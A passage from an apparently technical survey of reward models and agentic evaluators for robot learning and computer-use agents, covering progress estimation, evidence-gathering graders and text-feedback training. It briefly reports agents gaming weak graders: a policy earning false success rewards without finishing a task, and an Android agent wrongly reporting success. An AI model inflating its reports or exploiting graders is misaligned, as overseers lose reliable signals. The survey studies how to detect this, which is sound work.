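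The team tested Robometer on 976 videos from three institutions that no compared model had trained on. Each model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts. The main measure, *Kendall's tau*, is the share of pairs of attempts that a model ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly.

| Training | Correlation with time, successful videos | Kendall's tau | Average gap in final score between success and failure |
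|---|---|---|---|
| Progress and success only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Plus comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Plus failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Comparisons greatly improved the ranking of attempts but barely changed the correlation with time, so the first column alone doesn't show their benefit. (The paper's text gives the last tau as 0.66.) The better version of RoboReward on this test scored 0.50, and Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data. Robometer's larger dataset therefore accounts for more of its lead than its method does.

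On a real arm, reinforcement learning with Robometer raised a policy's success rate from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, compared with 55% for RoboReward. Robometer also detected when an attempt was finished, so people only had to reset the scene. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward brought no improvement. RoboReward often gave full marks for picking up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. The comparison is somewhat unfair because RoboReward was designed to grade finished attempts, not to detect when one is over.

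Robometer can't detect contact forces or a loose grip until their effects are visible. It also reads only a sample of the frames, so in a long task it may miss an earlier event that matters later.

### Why time is a poor label for progress

Robometer still bases its progress targets for successful demonstrations on elapsed time alone. If a robot spends the first half of a successful video missing the drawer handle, the label reaches 0.5 before the drawer has moved. A model trained on many such labels can learn that progress rises whenever an arm keeps moving, which is roughly true in demonstrations but often false when a robot is learning.

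Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Yuheng*, tested whether models could tell which of two frames from the same video showed more progress, or whether the two were about level. Robometer was right for 80.1% of pairs from successful attempts but only 63.2% from unsuccessful ones. They also trained two versions of their own 27-billion-parameter model, Yuheng, one with elapsed time as the label and one with labels for what the robot had achieved. The mean absolute error was 24.6 percentage points for the first version and 9.8 for the second. The second version also trained on failed attempts, which the first couldn't use, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

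### ReSTEP and REMORA: progress that can fall

Wang and colleagues built ReSTEP, a dataset in which people marked real mistakes. It has 3,156 recordings of one type of robot either turning parcels to expose their labels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. In 263 of the recordings, the robot makes a mistake, such as dropping a bottle, and recovers. All of them end in success.

Each stage of a task has a fixed share of the progress, and without mistakes the target rises evenly through the stage. During a mistake the target falls by

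$$\beta = \min\left(\alpha, \frac{v}{L}\right)$$

per frame, where $\alpha$ is the rate at which it was rising, $v$ is the progress when the mistake began, and $L$ is the length of the mistake in frames. The second term stops the target from going below 0. Suppose a stage runs from 0.25 to 0.50 over 100 frames, so $\alpha$ is 0.0025. If a mistake starts at frame 40 and lasts 20 frames, the target falls from 0.35 to 0.30. It then has to rise twice as fast as before, by 0.005 per frame, to reach 0.50 on time.

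These targets are better than elapsed time, but they don't measure how much progress a mistake undid. A bottle that falls in half a second lowers the target less than a slow but harmless fumble.

REMORA, the model that Wang and colleagues trained on this data, also has to handle images that fit more than one stage. Suppose an empty gripper above a bin could be about to pick up the bottle, at a progress of 0.2, or have just put it away, at 0.8. A model trained to minimise squared error will predict the average, which is 0.5 if the two are equally likely. But at 0.5 the robot is holding the bottle up for scanning, which the image clearly doesn't show. Predicting a distribution doesn't avoid this if the model then averages it, as Robometer does.

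REMORA assigns probabilities to 201 levels of progress, finds the peaks, and reports the one closest to its previous estimate. If it last reported 0.78, for example, it picks a peak at 0.8 over one further away. It can still report a fall in progress when the peaks move down. Its memory of earlier frames helps rule out stages that don't fit. An early mistake could persist, though, because each estimate depends on the last.

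The table compares REMORA with a version that reports the median of the same distribution, and with SARM, an earlier model that also uses stage labels:

| Model | Parcels: error | Parcels: rank correlation with labels | Bottles: error | Bottles: rank correlation with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMORA | 0.011 | 0.999 | 0.033 | 0.959 |
| REMORA with the median | 0.011 | 0.999 | 0.060 | 0.870 |
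| SARM | 0.018 | 0.988 | 0.035 | 0.978 |

A median can jump from 0.2 to 0.8 when the probabilities of those two values shift from 55–45 to 45–55. Choosing a peak nearly halved the error on the bottle task, where 25 of the 120 test recordings contain mistakes, but did not help on the parcel task, where only one of 196 recordings does.

REMORA's advantage over SARM is less clear. Its estimates are much smoother, but on the bottle task their error is only slightly lower, and SARM orders the frames better. Only about 3% of the labelled frames in the bottle data show mistakes, so these averages mostly measure accuracy when nothing is going wrong. Wang and colleagues haven't yet trained a policy with REMORA's estimates.

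### ProcVLM and Yuheng: two replacements for the clock

REMORA needs stage labels for each new task. ProcVLM and Yuheng are designed to work on many tasks, and both get their training labels from large vision-language models instead of human annotators.

To label progress, *ProcVLM* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) divides each video into subtasks. Longer subtasks get a larger share of the progress, within limits. If one of four subtasks takes up 70% of a video and the others 10% each, the long one gets 36% of the progress and the others 21% each. Within a subtask, progress rises in proportion to how much the image changes, so a robot that stands still gains almost nothing. However, the labels can never fall, because any change in the image raises them, even when the robot drops a cup.

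ProcVLM writes out the remaining actions before it gives a score. On a test with one example per task, it scored 0.79 at telling success from failure, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The score fell only to 0.76 without the written reasoning, but to 0.59 without the large-scale training on subtasks.

Yuheng, from November 2026, uses a single demonstration of the task as a measuring scale. The user picks a few key images and gives each a progress value $p_i$. The model then compares the current image with them, assigns each a probability $\pi_i$, and reports

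$$\hat{p} = \sum_i \pi_i p_i$$

The values assigned to the key images determine how much credit a step such as touching the drawer earns, which an instruction like "close the drawer" doesn't specify. When Liu and colleagues changed the value of the middle image from 20% to 60%, Yuheng's estimate for that moment moved from 20.3% to 59.9%. The demonstration can also come from a different body. Given four images of a human hand putting a cucumber in a crate, Yuheng scored a robot hand's failed attempt at 42% after the grasp and 1% after the hand dropped the cucumber.

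Yuheng's training labels can fall during a rollout because the large model that assigns them doesn't assume that later frames show more progress. The model first writes a rubric for each task, then scores the frames against it. Yuheng needed only 16,321 rollouts, about one sixty-fifth of Robometer's total.

Liu and colleagues tested it on 1,101 new rollouts, 60% of them unsuccessful. Errors are in percentage points, and the last column shows how often a model's final score fell in the correct third of the scale:

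| Model | Error, successful | Error, unsuccessful | Correct final third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuheng-27B | 9.3 | 10.2 | 78.7% |
| Yuheng-4B | 11.1 | 11.4 | 74.1% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 9.4 | 14.1 | 80.9% |
| RoboReward 8B | 15.5 | 20.9 | 57.3% |
| Robometer-4B | 18.9 | 26.2 | 54.6% |

The most informative comparison is with OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, which received the same key images. Without special training, it was slightly better than Yuheng at judging the final outcome, but worse at tracking progress through failed attempts. Robometer and RoboReward do not accept demonstrations, so they had only the instruction as a guide. People checked and corrected the test labels, but those labels came from the same annotation process as Yuheng's training labels.

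Yuheng processes each image separately, so it may confuse opening a drawer with closing it. It also averages over the key images, so a view that fits both the start and the end would get a score in the middle. REMORA's memory and choice of peaks address these problems, but so far only for two tasks.

ProcVLM has the stronger evidence from robot learning. Feng and colleagues adapted ProcVLM, Robometer and a third reward model, RoboDopamine, to two simulated tasks, then used each to train a policy. The three gave similar results on the easier task, and ProcVLM gave the highest final success rate on the harder one. They also used ProcVLM's scores to label the actions in 50 demonstrations as positive or negative for a real robot that stacks bowls, then trained its policy with these labels as an extra input. The policy scored 83.3% on a success measure that gives partial credit, compared with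 70.8% for ordinary imitation of the same demonstrations. That experiment didn't test any other reward model. Liu and colleagues leave training a robot with Yuheng to future work.

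## Evaluators that gather evidence and revise their verdict

A progress reward model scores only the images it receives, and most judges grade only what is in their prompt. If a robot's gripper hides the cup in those images, or the prompt omits the file the agent was supposed to save, the score is partly a guess. Some researchers therefore treat grading as a multi-stage task in which the evaluator chooses what to look at, checks doubtful points with tools, reconsiders its verdict, and can decline to give a score.

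### Reward as an Agent: grading a generated video

*Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents such an evaluator for models that generate videos of robots. The policy is the video generator, and a rollout is a finished video that should follow an instruction, such as opening a refrigerator drawer. No unit test can check whether the robot in the video grasped the handle. When the team trained a generator with two general-purpose video reward models, the videos hardly improved. One video in which an obstruction hid the physical defects still scored 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality.

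The evaluator works as follows:

1. A vision-language model describes 32 evenly spaced frames without access to the instruction.
2. Separately, it lists the actions, objects, order and outcomes that the instruction requires. This list then stays fixed.
3. It compares the description with the list and rates task completion, physical plausibility and visual quality, citing frames as evidence.
4. It re-examines doubtful moments in the original frames and in enlarged crops. A motion tracker, CoTracker3, adds the paths of points in the scene.
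5. Another tool, WMReward, measures how much the video departs from a world model's predictions, and the evaluator reviews its verdict in light of the result.
6. An audit looks for missed requirements, invented requirements and contradictions, and allows up to three rounds of repair. A written argument without support from the images can't overturn a visual judgement.

Hiding the instruction from the model in the first stage makes it less likely to report an action just because the task calls for it. The tools provide evidence but never add to the score directly. For example, a cup that moves with the gripper might be stuck to it by a flaw in the video.

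A fixed formula then combines the three ratings:

$$R = (0.70T + 0.20P + 0.10V)(0.5 + 0.5P)$$

Task completion $T$ is 1 if the task is complete, 0.8 if mostly complete, 0.45 if partially complete and 0 if failed. Physical plausibility $P$ is 1, 0.75 or 0.25, and visual quality $V$ is 1, 0.8 or 0.3.

Without a further rule, this formula would sometimes reward failure more than progress. A flawless-looking video in which the robot achieves nothing has $T = 0$, $P = 1$ and $V = 1$, which gives $0.30 \times 1 = 0.30$. An ugly, implausible video in which the robot partly succeeds has $T = 0.45$, $P = 0.25$ and $V = 0.3$, which gives $0.395 \times 0.625 \approx 0.25$. A gate therefore sets the reward to 0 if the evidence establishes failure. In one example, the robot never grasped the green cube it was meant to move, but the video looked plausible and would have scored 0.28 without the gate.

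### Unclear videos and invalid scores

The reward is also 0 if the video is too unclear to justify any credit. This removes the incentive to hide the outcome with blur, but a real success hidden by an obstruction also gets 0.

If the evaluator itself fails, for example because a tool crashes, it marks the score as invalid, and the training system has to retry the evaluation or exclude the rollout. For example, if two videos score 0.86 and 0.595 and the evaluation of a third crashes, counting the crash as 0 would make the group's mean 0.485, and GRPO would reinforce the 0.595 video as better than average. Excluding the third video raises the mean to 0.73, which puts the 0.595 video below average. Li and colleagues skip any group with fewer than two valid scores.

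An evaluation can be invalid even when every tool works. In one example, a robot had to move a box with one arm while keeping the other still. The evaluator found no sign that the box had moved, but it did not determine whether the other arm had stayed still, so it withheld the score. The service still returned a 0 as a placeholder, and a training program that ignored the accompanying flag would have treated that 0 as a real reward.

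### What each stage contributed

Li and colleagues added the stages one at a time and tested each version on 180 videos. In 60 of them, the robot failed or the outcome was impossible to see. Some of these were edited clips, such as one that repeated its first frame throughout. Another 20 showed partial or complete progress. These are the results with Doubao 2.1 Pro, a model from ByteDance:

| Version | Reasonable rewards (of 180) | Positive rewards for failed or unclear clips (of 60) | Zero rewards for clips with progress (of 20) |
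|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | 132 | 50 | 1 |
| Stages up to closer visual inspection | 169 | 35 | 1 |
| Plus motion tracking | 170 | 37 | 3 |
| Plus WMReward and reflection | 172 | 40 | 3 |
| Plus audit and repair | 174 | 48 | 3 |
| Plus failure gate | 178 | 0 | 0 |

Before the gate, the later stages increased the number of undeserved rewards from 35 to 48, but they didn't necessarily make the verdicts worse. The formula can't give less than 0.05, so a video that the evaluator correctly judges a failure still earns a reward until the gate applies. Some of the increase may come from videos whose verdict changed from "too unclear", which scores 0, to "failed".

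The gate depends on an accurate verdict, and the other stages do seem to help produce one. Removing any one of them from the full system led to five or six undeserved rewards and two to four undeserved zeros. But the team had used the same 180 videos to revise the system through 16 versions, so almost any change to the final version might look harmful on them. The reference labels were automatic, and Doubao itself judged which rewards were reasonable. When the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next did the grading, Doubao accepted 159 rewards, and three failed or unclear clips still received a reward above zero.

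The team also trained three video generators with Doubao as the evaluator, using a new sampling method that adds more randomness to the moving parts of a scene. Their accuracy on PAI-Bench, which poses questions about the content of each generated video, rose by 0.80, 3.08 and 2.88 points. One generator scored 83.87 before training. With the same evaluator, it scored 84.03 after training with an existing sampling method and 85.63 with the new one. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from the new sampling method, although the score before training may be for a different video resolution. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they still need matched training runs, human evaluation and measurements of running costs. They also acknowledge that better videos don't establish better robot control.

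### ProgressCompass: working out which step the robot is on

Examining the current image more closely doesn't help when the evaluator needs a fact about the past. *ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must take three red blocks in order from left to right, moving each onto a green mat and then back to its original place. One image may not show where the block in the gripper came from or whether the block to its left has already been moved. The moments just before and just after the robot puts a block down also look nearly identical, the same ambiguity that arises in REMORA with an empty gripper above a bin.

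The team built ContextProgress-Bench, a set of 120 recordings of 24 tasks that have this problem, and tested five progress reward models on it. Each model scored every recording twice in the same input format, once with the instruction for the whole task and once with a hand-written instruction for the current step that included any information it needed about the past. The table shows the mean absolute error in percentage points. In the middle column, the model's estimate for each step also starts from the true progress at that point. In the last column, it starts from where the model's previous estimate ended.

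| Model | Whole instruction | Current step, true starting point | Current step, model's own starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDopamine | 15.6 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| ProgressLM | 18.0 | 4.2 | 16.7 |
| VLAC | 24.4 | 4.5 | 17.1 |
| Robometer | 25.4 | 4.9 | 11.4 |
| TOPReward | 31.0 | 6.7 | 9.4 |

With the right context, the errors fell by 77–82%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models can estimate progress but go wrong without that context, even when they have access to the whole history.

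However, the true starting point reveals much of the answer. The recordings average 4.6 steps, so each step covers about 22 points. If progress rises evenly, always answering with the midpoint of the correct step would give an error of around 5 points. The last column therefore better measures what the context adds. There the error falls by 7% to 70%, although people still supplied the boundaries between steps.

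ProgressCompass supplies the context automatically. It wraps a loop of general-purpose models around Robometer, which it leaves unchanged:

1. The *Orienter*, a vision-language model, plans the steps, describes the next one, and predicts what the images should show once it is done.
2. Robometer scores only the frames since that step began, and a high score suggests that the step is complete.
3. The *Verifier*, another vision-language model, compares frames from the start, middle and apparent end of the step with the prediction. It counts uncertain evidence as a rejection.
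4. The *Navigator*, which works only with text, records each accepted step and calls the Orienter again.

If the loop has accepted two of the six block movements and Robometer puts the third at 50%, the overall estimate is $(2 + 0.5)/6$, or 42%.

With this loop, Robometer's error fell 63%, from 25.4 to 9.3 points, without any hand-written context. The team also made 15 mismatched examples, some of which cut a video short but kept the full instruction. On those, Robometer alone was off by 32.7 points and ProgressCompass by 7.3.

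When the Verifier didn't receive the predicted outcome, the error at the end of each step doubled from 8.6 to 17.2 points, and the number of recordings that stalled on an unverified step rose from 7 to 40.

A wrong rejection only delays the loop's estimate, but a wrong acceptance enters the record and can mislead every later step. Suppose Robometer signals completion too early on 20% of steps, and the Verifier accepts a quarter of these false signals. Over six steps, the chance of at least one false completion is 26%, compared with 74% without the Verifier. However, the Verifier may check a step up to eight times, so it has more chances to accept an unfinished step. If each check independently had a 10% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance in eight checks would be 57%.

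Zhang and colleagues measured how well ProgressCompass annotates recordings, so its value as a training reward is still unknown.

### Demo2Reward: revising the evaluator's instructions

An evaluator can also revise its verdicts before training starts. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) first trained a simulated robot to fit a nut onto a peg, using an off-the-shelf vision-language model to judge whether each attempt had succeeded. The model often labeled an attempt a success as soon as the robot picked up the nut, so the policy collected more and more of these rewards without ever completing the task.

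Their method, Demo2Reward, rewrites the model's instructions using 3 to 10 demonstrations. It cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and end at successive moments, and a human-provided label marks whether the task is complete by the end of each clip. A second vision-language model receives a demonstration and some of the grader's mistakes, and proposes a new instruction. Demo2Reward keeps the new version only if it improves

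$$\text{TNR} + 0.01 \cdot \text{TPR}$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the grader correctly rejects, and TPR is the share of successes it recognises. This repeats 100 times.

When the robot's task was to put a can in a bin, the rate of false successes fell from 26.1% to 0%, but the share of true successes that the grader recognised also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. That loss barely lowers the score, because recognised true successes have a weight of only 0.01. The original instruction scores 0.749 and the final one 1.007. An instruction that made the grader reject everything would score 1.000, almost as much as the final one, but would teach the policy nothing. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore run the search several times from different starting points and keep the best result.

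The new instructions mostly add visible details, such as describing the nut as "a gray circular object". Some describe the scene incorrectly but still work, including one that calls a blue stick red, apparently because that matches how the model perceives it.

Demo2Reward also improved training, raising success rates on simulated tasks by up to 40% over the original instruction. When a real robot was trained to put a lid on a pot, its success rate after about 100 attempts was 20% higher with Demo2Reward, and similar to that of a policy trained with a manually defined success test.

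The rates of 0% and 68.8% come from the same demonstrations that guided the search. All of these were expert attempts, so the unfinished clips show the task going well. They don't include a can landing beside the bin, or other outcomes a policy might produce during training. Gumbsch and colleagues also warn that the instruction may overfit to the camera view in the demonstrations.

### Computer tasks: checking what really happened

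On a computer, an evaluator can inspect more than images. In one case from *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an Android agent had to record one video but recorded three clips and reported success. A judge that saw the final screenshot accepted the result, as did a checking script that a language model had written for the task. The VeriCUA evaluator looked in the phone's media store and found the extra clips.

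VeriCUA first explores the apps and files, then writes a rubric for the task and chooses checks for each requirement. Every finding must cite a check that VeriCUA ran. VeriCUA can use the agent's claim of success to decide where to look, but not as proof that a requirement was met. When it has access to the computer after an attempt, it can confirm a requirement with one reading of lasting data, such as a saved file, but needs two separate checks to reject it. If the evidence is inconclusive, VeriCUA abstains.

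| Test environment | False positives, judge with final screenshot | False positives, VeriCUA | Cases VeriCUA decided | Accuracy on decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 7.7% | 82% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 27.9% | 13.9% | 78% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 5.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

Both evaluators used Gemini 3 Flash. About 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false positives on OSWorld were attempts that the benchmark's official checker had wrongly failed.

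Abstaining improves accuracy, but it complicates training. Counting abstentions as failures punishes some real successes. Excluding them means the policy learns less from tasks whose results are hard to check, which may be where it most needs feedback.

The advantage shrinks when the evaluator has only a recording. On 1,019 recordings with human labels, VeriCUA was right 87.2% of the time, and a single call to the same model was right 87.0% of the time. The gap was wider on the 284 hardest recordings, at 70.4% against 57.0%. But a better model can sometimes replace a more thorough procedure. A single call to Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, was right on 89.7% of the full set and 69.7% of the hardest recordings.

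Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used the name *VeriCUA* for a different system, which learns what to check. In one task, an agent had to add notes to every slide. A single slide without notes would prove failure, but GPT-5.4, as the judge, asked for a comparison of every slide and never reached a verdict. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to choose its checks and decide when to stop, while a separate, fixed model operated the computer. This judge agreed with the official results 74.1% of the time on average over three benchmarks, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.4 with examples in its prompt.

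The evaluator also served as a reward for training an agent. The trained agent solved 47.14% of 280 tasks at least once in four attempts, up from 43.93% before training, a gain of nine tasks. With an untrained evaluator of the same design, the figure was 45.71%, a gain of five tasks. These differences are small, but they come from agents that the evaluator helped train.

### Slower grading, shared errors and overturned verdicts

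Reinforcement learning needs a score for every rollout, so grading time adds up quickly. One pass of Sun and colleagues' evaluator takes about 100 seconds on AndroidWorld. ProgressCompass took 114.7 seconds per recording, or 39.5 when it processed up to five at once.

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* that their evaluator, SAURON, cost $298 to grade 100 rollouts of a personal assistant, compared with $76 for a judge that read only the assistant's final response. At SAURON's rate, grading a training step with 512 rollouts, as in DeepSeek-R1's training, would cost about $1,500. The cheaper judge was far less accurate at finding unmet criteria, scoring 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.96 for SAURON.

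Some designs limit how much the evaluator investigates. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an evaluator that checks the final screen first, then earlier screenshots if the final one is inconclusive, and queries the system itself only as a last resort. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), an agent explores a code repository once and writes a rubric for the task. A judge without tools then applies the rubric to every proposed change, so the compute-heavy exploration isn't repeated for each rollout.

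Stages that run on the same model can share its errors, as can several rubrics applied by one judge. Reward as an Agent uses the same vision-language model for most of its stages, and ProgressCompass uses two sizes of Qwen3.5. Adding a different source of evidence helps more than re-examining the same one. Sun and colleagues reached 80.9% agreement with the official AndroidWorld results by combining three passes that relied on code and stored data. Adding a pass that could also inspect images raised agreement to 87.0%.

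SAURON reduces shared errors by having one model investigate and a program or an isolated model call check its claims. In one example, an assistant's saved report gave a total of $1,147 for Amazon purchases, but the account data it had retrieved gave $1,832.48. The investigator must cite where it found each figure, and the checker compares the claim with that source without seeing the investigator's reasoning. SAURON detected 97% of deliberately inserted failures and raised false alarms on 2% of matching clean cases. Criteria that it can't settle within its budget count as unmet, so some correct work loses reward.

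An evaluator can also alter evidence while gathering it. Wang and colleagues note that their evaluator's clicks may change the state it is checking, which is one reason they allow only one evaluation per attempt. Sun and colleagues avoid this on live machines by limiting the evaluator to a fixed list of read-only operations.

Reflection can replace a correct verdict with a wrong one. When Li and colleagues added WMReward and reflection to the version that used Qwen, the number of reasonable rewards fell from 148 to 146, so at least two acceptable scores became unacceptable. Removing the same stage from the complete system lowered the number from 159 to 142, so reflection seems to help overall, but these totals don't show how many correct verdicts it overturned.

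## Feedback in words as the training signal

An evaluator that investigates a rollout often writes an account of what went wrong, but training usually keeps only the score. A pass-or-fail reward likewise discards the error message when a program crashes. Several methods from 2026 train the policy on this text.

### What a zero leaves out

In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) give the example of a submitted program that crashed because it divided by zero. The error message gives the line number, 73, and the input that caused the crash. A pass-or-fail reward reduces this to 0, so the policy can't learn whether it misunderstood the whole problem or overlooked one special case. GRPO then penalises every part of the program equally, or provides no learning signal if every attempt in the group failed.

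*Reflexion* (2023) was an early method that used feedback in words. As Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agent-Reflex*, a Reflexion agent writes a critique of its failed attempt, and the critique goes into the prompt for later attempts. Reflexion doesn't train the model's weights, so the agent loses the lesson once the critique is no longer in the prompt.

### Scoring the same attempt twice

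Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter and colleagues introduced in January 2026, puts the lesson into the weights. It works as follows:

1. The policy writes a program $y$ for a problem $x$, and the environment returns feedback $f$.
2. A second prompt combines the problem with the feedback and, if another attempt in the group passed, that attempt as a correct solution.
3. With this longer prompt, the same model goes through the *original* program and computes how likely each possible next token is at every position. It writes nothing new.
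4. Training moves the model's ordinary predictions towards these better-informed ones.

In step 3 the model acts as a *self-teacher*. The training objective is to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \text{KL}(p_t \,\|\, q_t)$$

where $p_t$ is the model's ordinary prediction for position $t$, based on $x$ and the program so far. The self-teacher's prediction, $q_t$, also takes $f$ into account, and KL measures how far apart the two are. Each update treats $q_t$ as fixed, because the model could otherwise close the gap by learning to ignore the feedback.

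Each candidate token $v$ at position $t$ gets its own advantage:

$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

Suppose line 73 of the crashed program divides an area by a width that can be zero. With invented probabilities, the advantages might look like this:

| Position | Candidate token | Probability without the message | Probability with the message | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the program | `def` | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
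| Start of line 73 | `if` | 0.02 | 0.40 | +3.00 |
| Middle of line 73 | `/` | 0.90 | 0.30 | −1.10 |

The update leaves the start of the program alone, makes the division less likely, and makes a check for zero more likely, even though the program contained no such check. GRPO can only adjust the tokens the policy wrote.

Some evidence indicates that these differences track the real value of an action. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same comparison to a small text world where an agent must fetch a key and then open a door. The true advantages can be computed in this world, and the comparison estimated them with about 100 times fewer attempts than ordinary sampling.

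### SDPO against GRPO

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 recent programming-contest problems. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts. The tests used during training were a random half of those used for the final score, apparently on the same problems, so these figures are probably a poor guide to performance on new problems. A second experiment, in science and tool use, had separate test questions. The feedback there included correct solutions from the same group but no error messages, and SDPO's lead was smaller, at about 70% to 67%.

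To find out which feedback helped, the team varied what the self-teacher received in the programming task:

| Feedback | Accuracy after 60 training steps |
|---|---|
| Error message or failed test | 39.9% |
| Correct solution from the same group | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 44.5% |

Error messages alone did no better than GRPO, which reached 41.2% after 80 steps. Error messages were much more useful when the self-teacher also had a working solution. Adding the failed attempt to the prompt reduced accuracy because it made the self-teacher more likely to repeat that attempt.

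SDPO also depends on the model being able to interpret feedback. It did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B, an older and smaller model.

The most distinctive result comes from tests on single problems at test time. For nine problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved, the team compared repeated sampling, a Reflexion-style conversation that kept past feedback in the prompt, and SDPO, which updated the weights after each batch of 16 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, repeated sampling in 41.5% and the conversation in 35.6%. GRPO can do no better than repeated sampling before the first success. The conversation's prompt was full after about 1,000 attempts, so old feedback had to be dropped. The sample was small, and the team had excluded problems that none of the three methods solved. But the self-teacher's initial success rate was zero on most of the nine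 problems, so a model evidently doesn't need to know the answer to learn from its errors.

### Training the first attempt on the second

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, have the model write a new answer instead of re-scoring the old one. Llama-3.1-8B answers a question, the much larger Qwen3-235B critiques it, and Llama answers again with the critique in its prompt. They aim to improve the first answer, because users don't usually supply critiques.

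Their first method, RLTF-SD, trains the model to give the second answer when its prompt contains only the original question. The second answer $y_1$ gets the advantage

$$A = R(y_1) - \text{mean}\bigl(R(y_0)\bigr)$$

where the mean covers the group's *first* answers. Suppose four first answers are all wrong, and all four second answers are right. If GRPO compared the second answers with one another, each would get an advantage of 0, even though the critiques had worked perfectly. Comparing them with the first answers gives each +1.

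The second method, RLTF-FM, adds a simpler task, predicting the critique, to ordinary reinforcement learning. The model can then learn from a failed first attempt even if the second also fails.

These are the accuracies of first answers after training:

| Task | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts with critique | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
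| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

Putting critiques in the prompt and running GRPO over both attempts did not improve the first answer on three of the four tasks. The new methods helped a great deal with the puzzles but only slightly with mathematics. Replacing each critique with a sentence stating whether the answer was correct gave worse results with RLTF-SD, so the content of the critiques mattered. Some of the gain probably reflects the critic's knowledge, since the critic is nearly 30 times larger than the model in training, while SDPO does not need such a critic.

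### Going back to the turning point

Rewriting a whole attempt is wasteful if the agent's first mistake came late. *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), short for "reflect-then-retry reinforcement learning", restarts from the mistake. It uses groups of eight rollouts, four of which are ordinary attempts. The model reviews each attempt, writes a diagnosis, and identifies the turn where the trouble began. If the attempt needs improvement, the model retries from that turn with the diagnosis in its prompt. The other four rollouts join the original opening to the new ending and leave out the diagnosis, so the policy has to learn to make the correction unprompted.

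If a shopping agent picks the wrong colour on turn 6 of 9, the original and the retry share turns 1 to 5, so R3L assigns credit only from turn 6 onwards. R3L also multiplies the advantages of better-than-average rollouts by three, so that many failures don't outweigh a few successes. To maintain the model's ability to diagnose and retry, R3L trains it further on corrections that raised the reward.

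The ablation with Qwen2.5-1.5B shows how much of the improvement depends on the written diagnosis:

| Task | GRPO | R3L without reflection and retry | R3L |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 0.720 | 0.894 | 0.928 |
| WebShop | 0.614 | 0.628 | 0.663 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.474 | 0.562 | 0.721 |

On ALFWorld, most of the gain remains without any diagnosis, so it must come from the other changes to training. Reflection matters more on the other two tasks. Restricting credit to the part after the turning point had the smallest effect of the three main components. Removing this restriction lowered the ALFWorld score only to 0.914.

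The diagnoses were often unhelpful. With the 7-billion-parameter model, retries beat the original attempt 73.9% of the time on ALFWorld but only 36.5% on WebShop and 19.6% on ScienceWorld, a set of longer science tasks. The smaller model also needed a warm-up period before its diagnoses became useful.

### Agent-Reflex: learning from broken tools

Agents that use tools must also handle faulty feedback, such as a timeout or a service error. For Agent-Reflex (October 2026), Dong and colleagues collected 24,510 real tool errors and injected similar ones into 557 simulated environments. They ran nine language models in these environments, paired successes with failures on the same task, and had a model summarise the differences as 1,170 written recovery rules.

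The policy first imitates successful recoveries that it produced with a rule in its prompt. The training data omits the rule and includes only recoveries that passed a check of the final result. Reinforcement learning follows, with a mixture of clean and faulty tool responses. As in SDPO, the model scores each rollout twice, here with and without the rules for that environment. If $\Delta$ is the difference in a token's log-probability, the token gets the weight

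$$\gamma = \sigma(\beta\Delta)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same squeezing function as in STEP-GRM's token weights, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the weight responds to $\Delta$. The extra training term raises the probability of each token in proportion to its weight. Unlike SDPO's advantage, this weight is never negative, so a bad action gets a smaller push upwards, and only the ordinary outcome reward can push it down.

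Across five tool-use benchmarks, Agent-Reflex raised the average score of Qwen3-8B from 40.2 to 58.6. The same model scored 44.7 with Reflexion and 53.6 with the best competing training method. On a benchmark with unreliable tools and users, the score rose from 12.3 to 29.1. Removing the double scoring lowered the scores on the two parts of that benchmark from 45.9 to 43.7 and from 12.3 to 9.5. Removing the recoveries that started from the agent's own mistakes caused larger drops of 4.6 and 3.4 points, so imitating checked recoveries seems to provide much of the benefit.

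### Wrong and vague feedback

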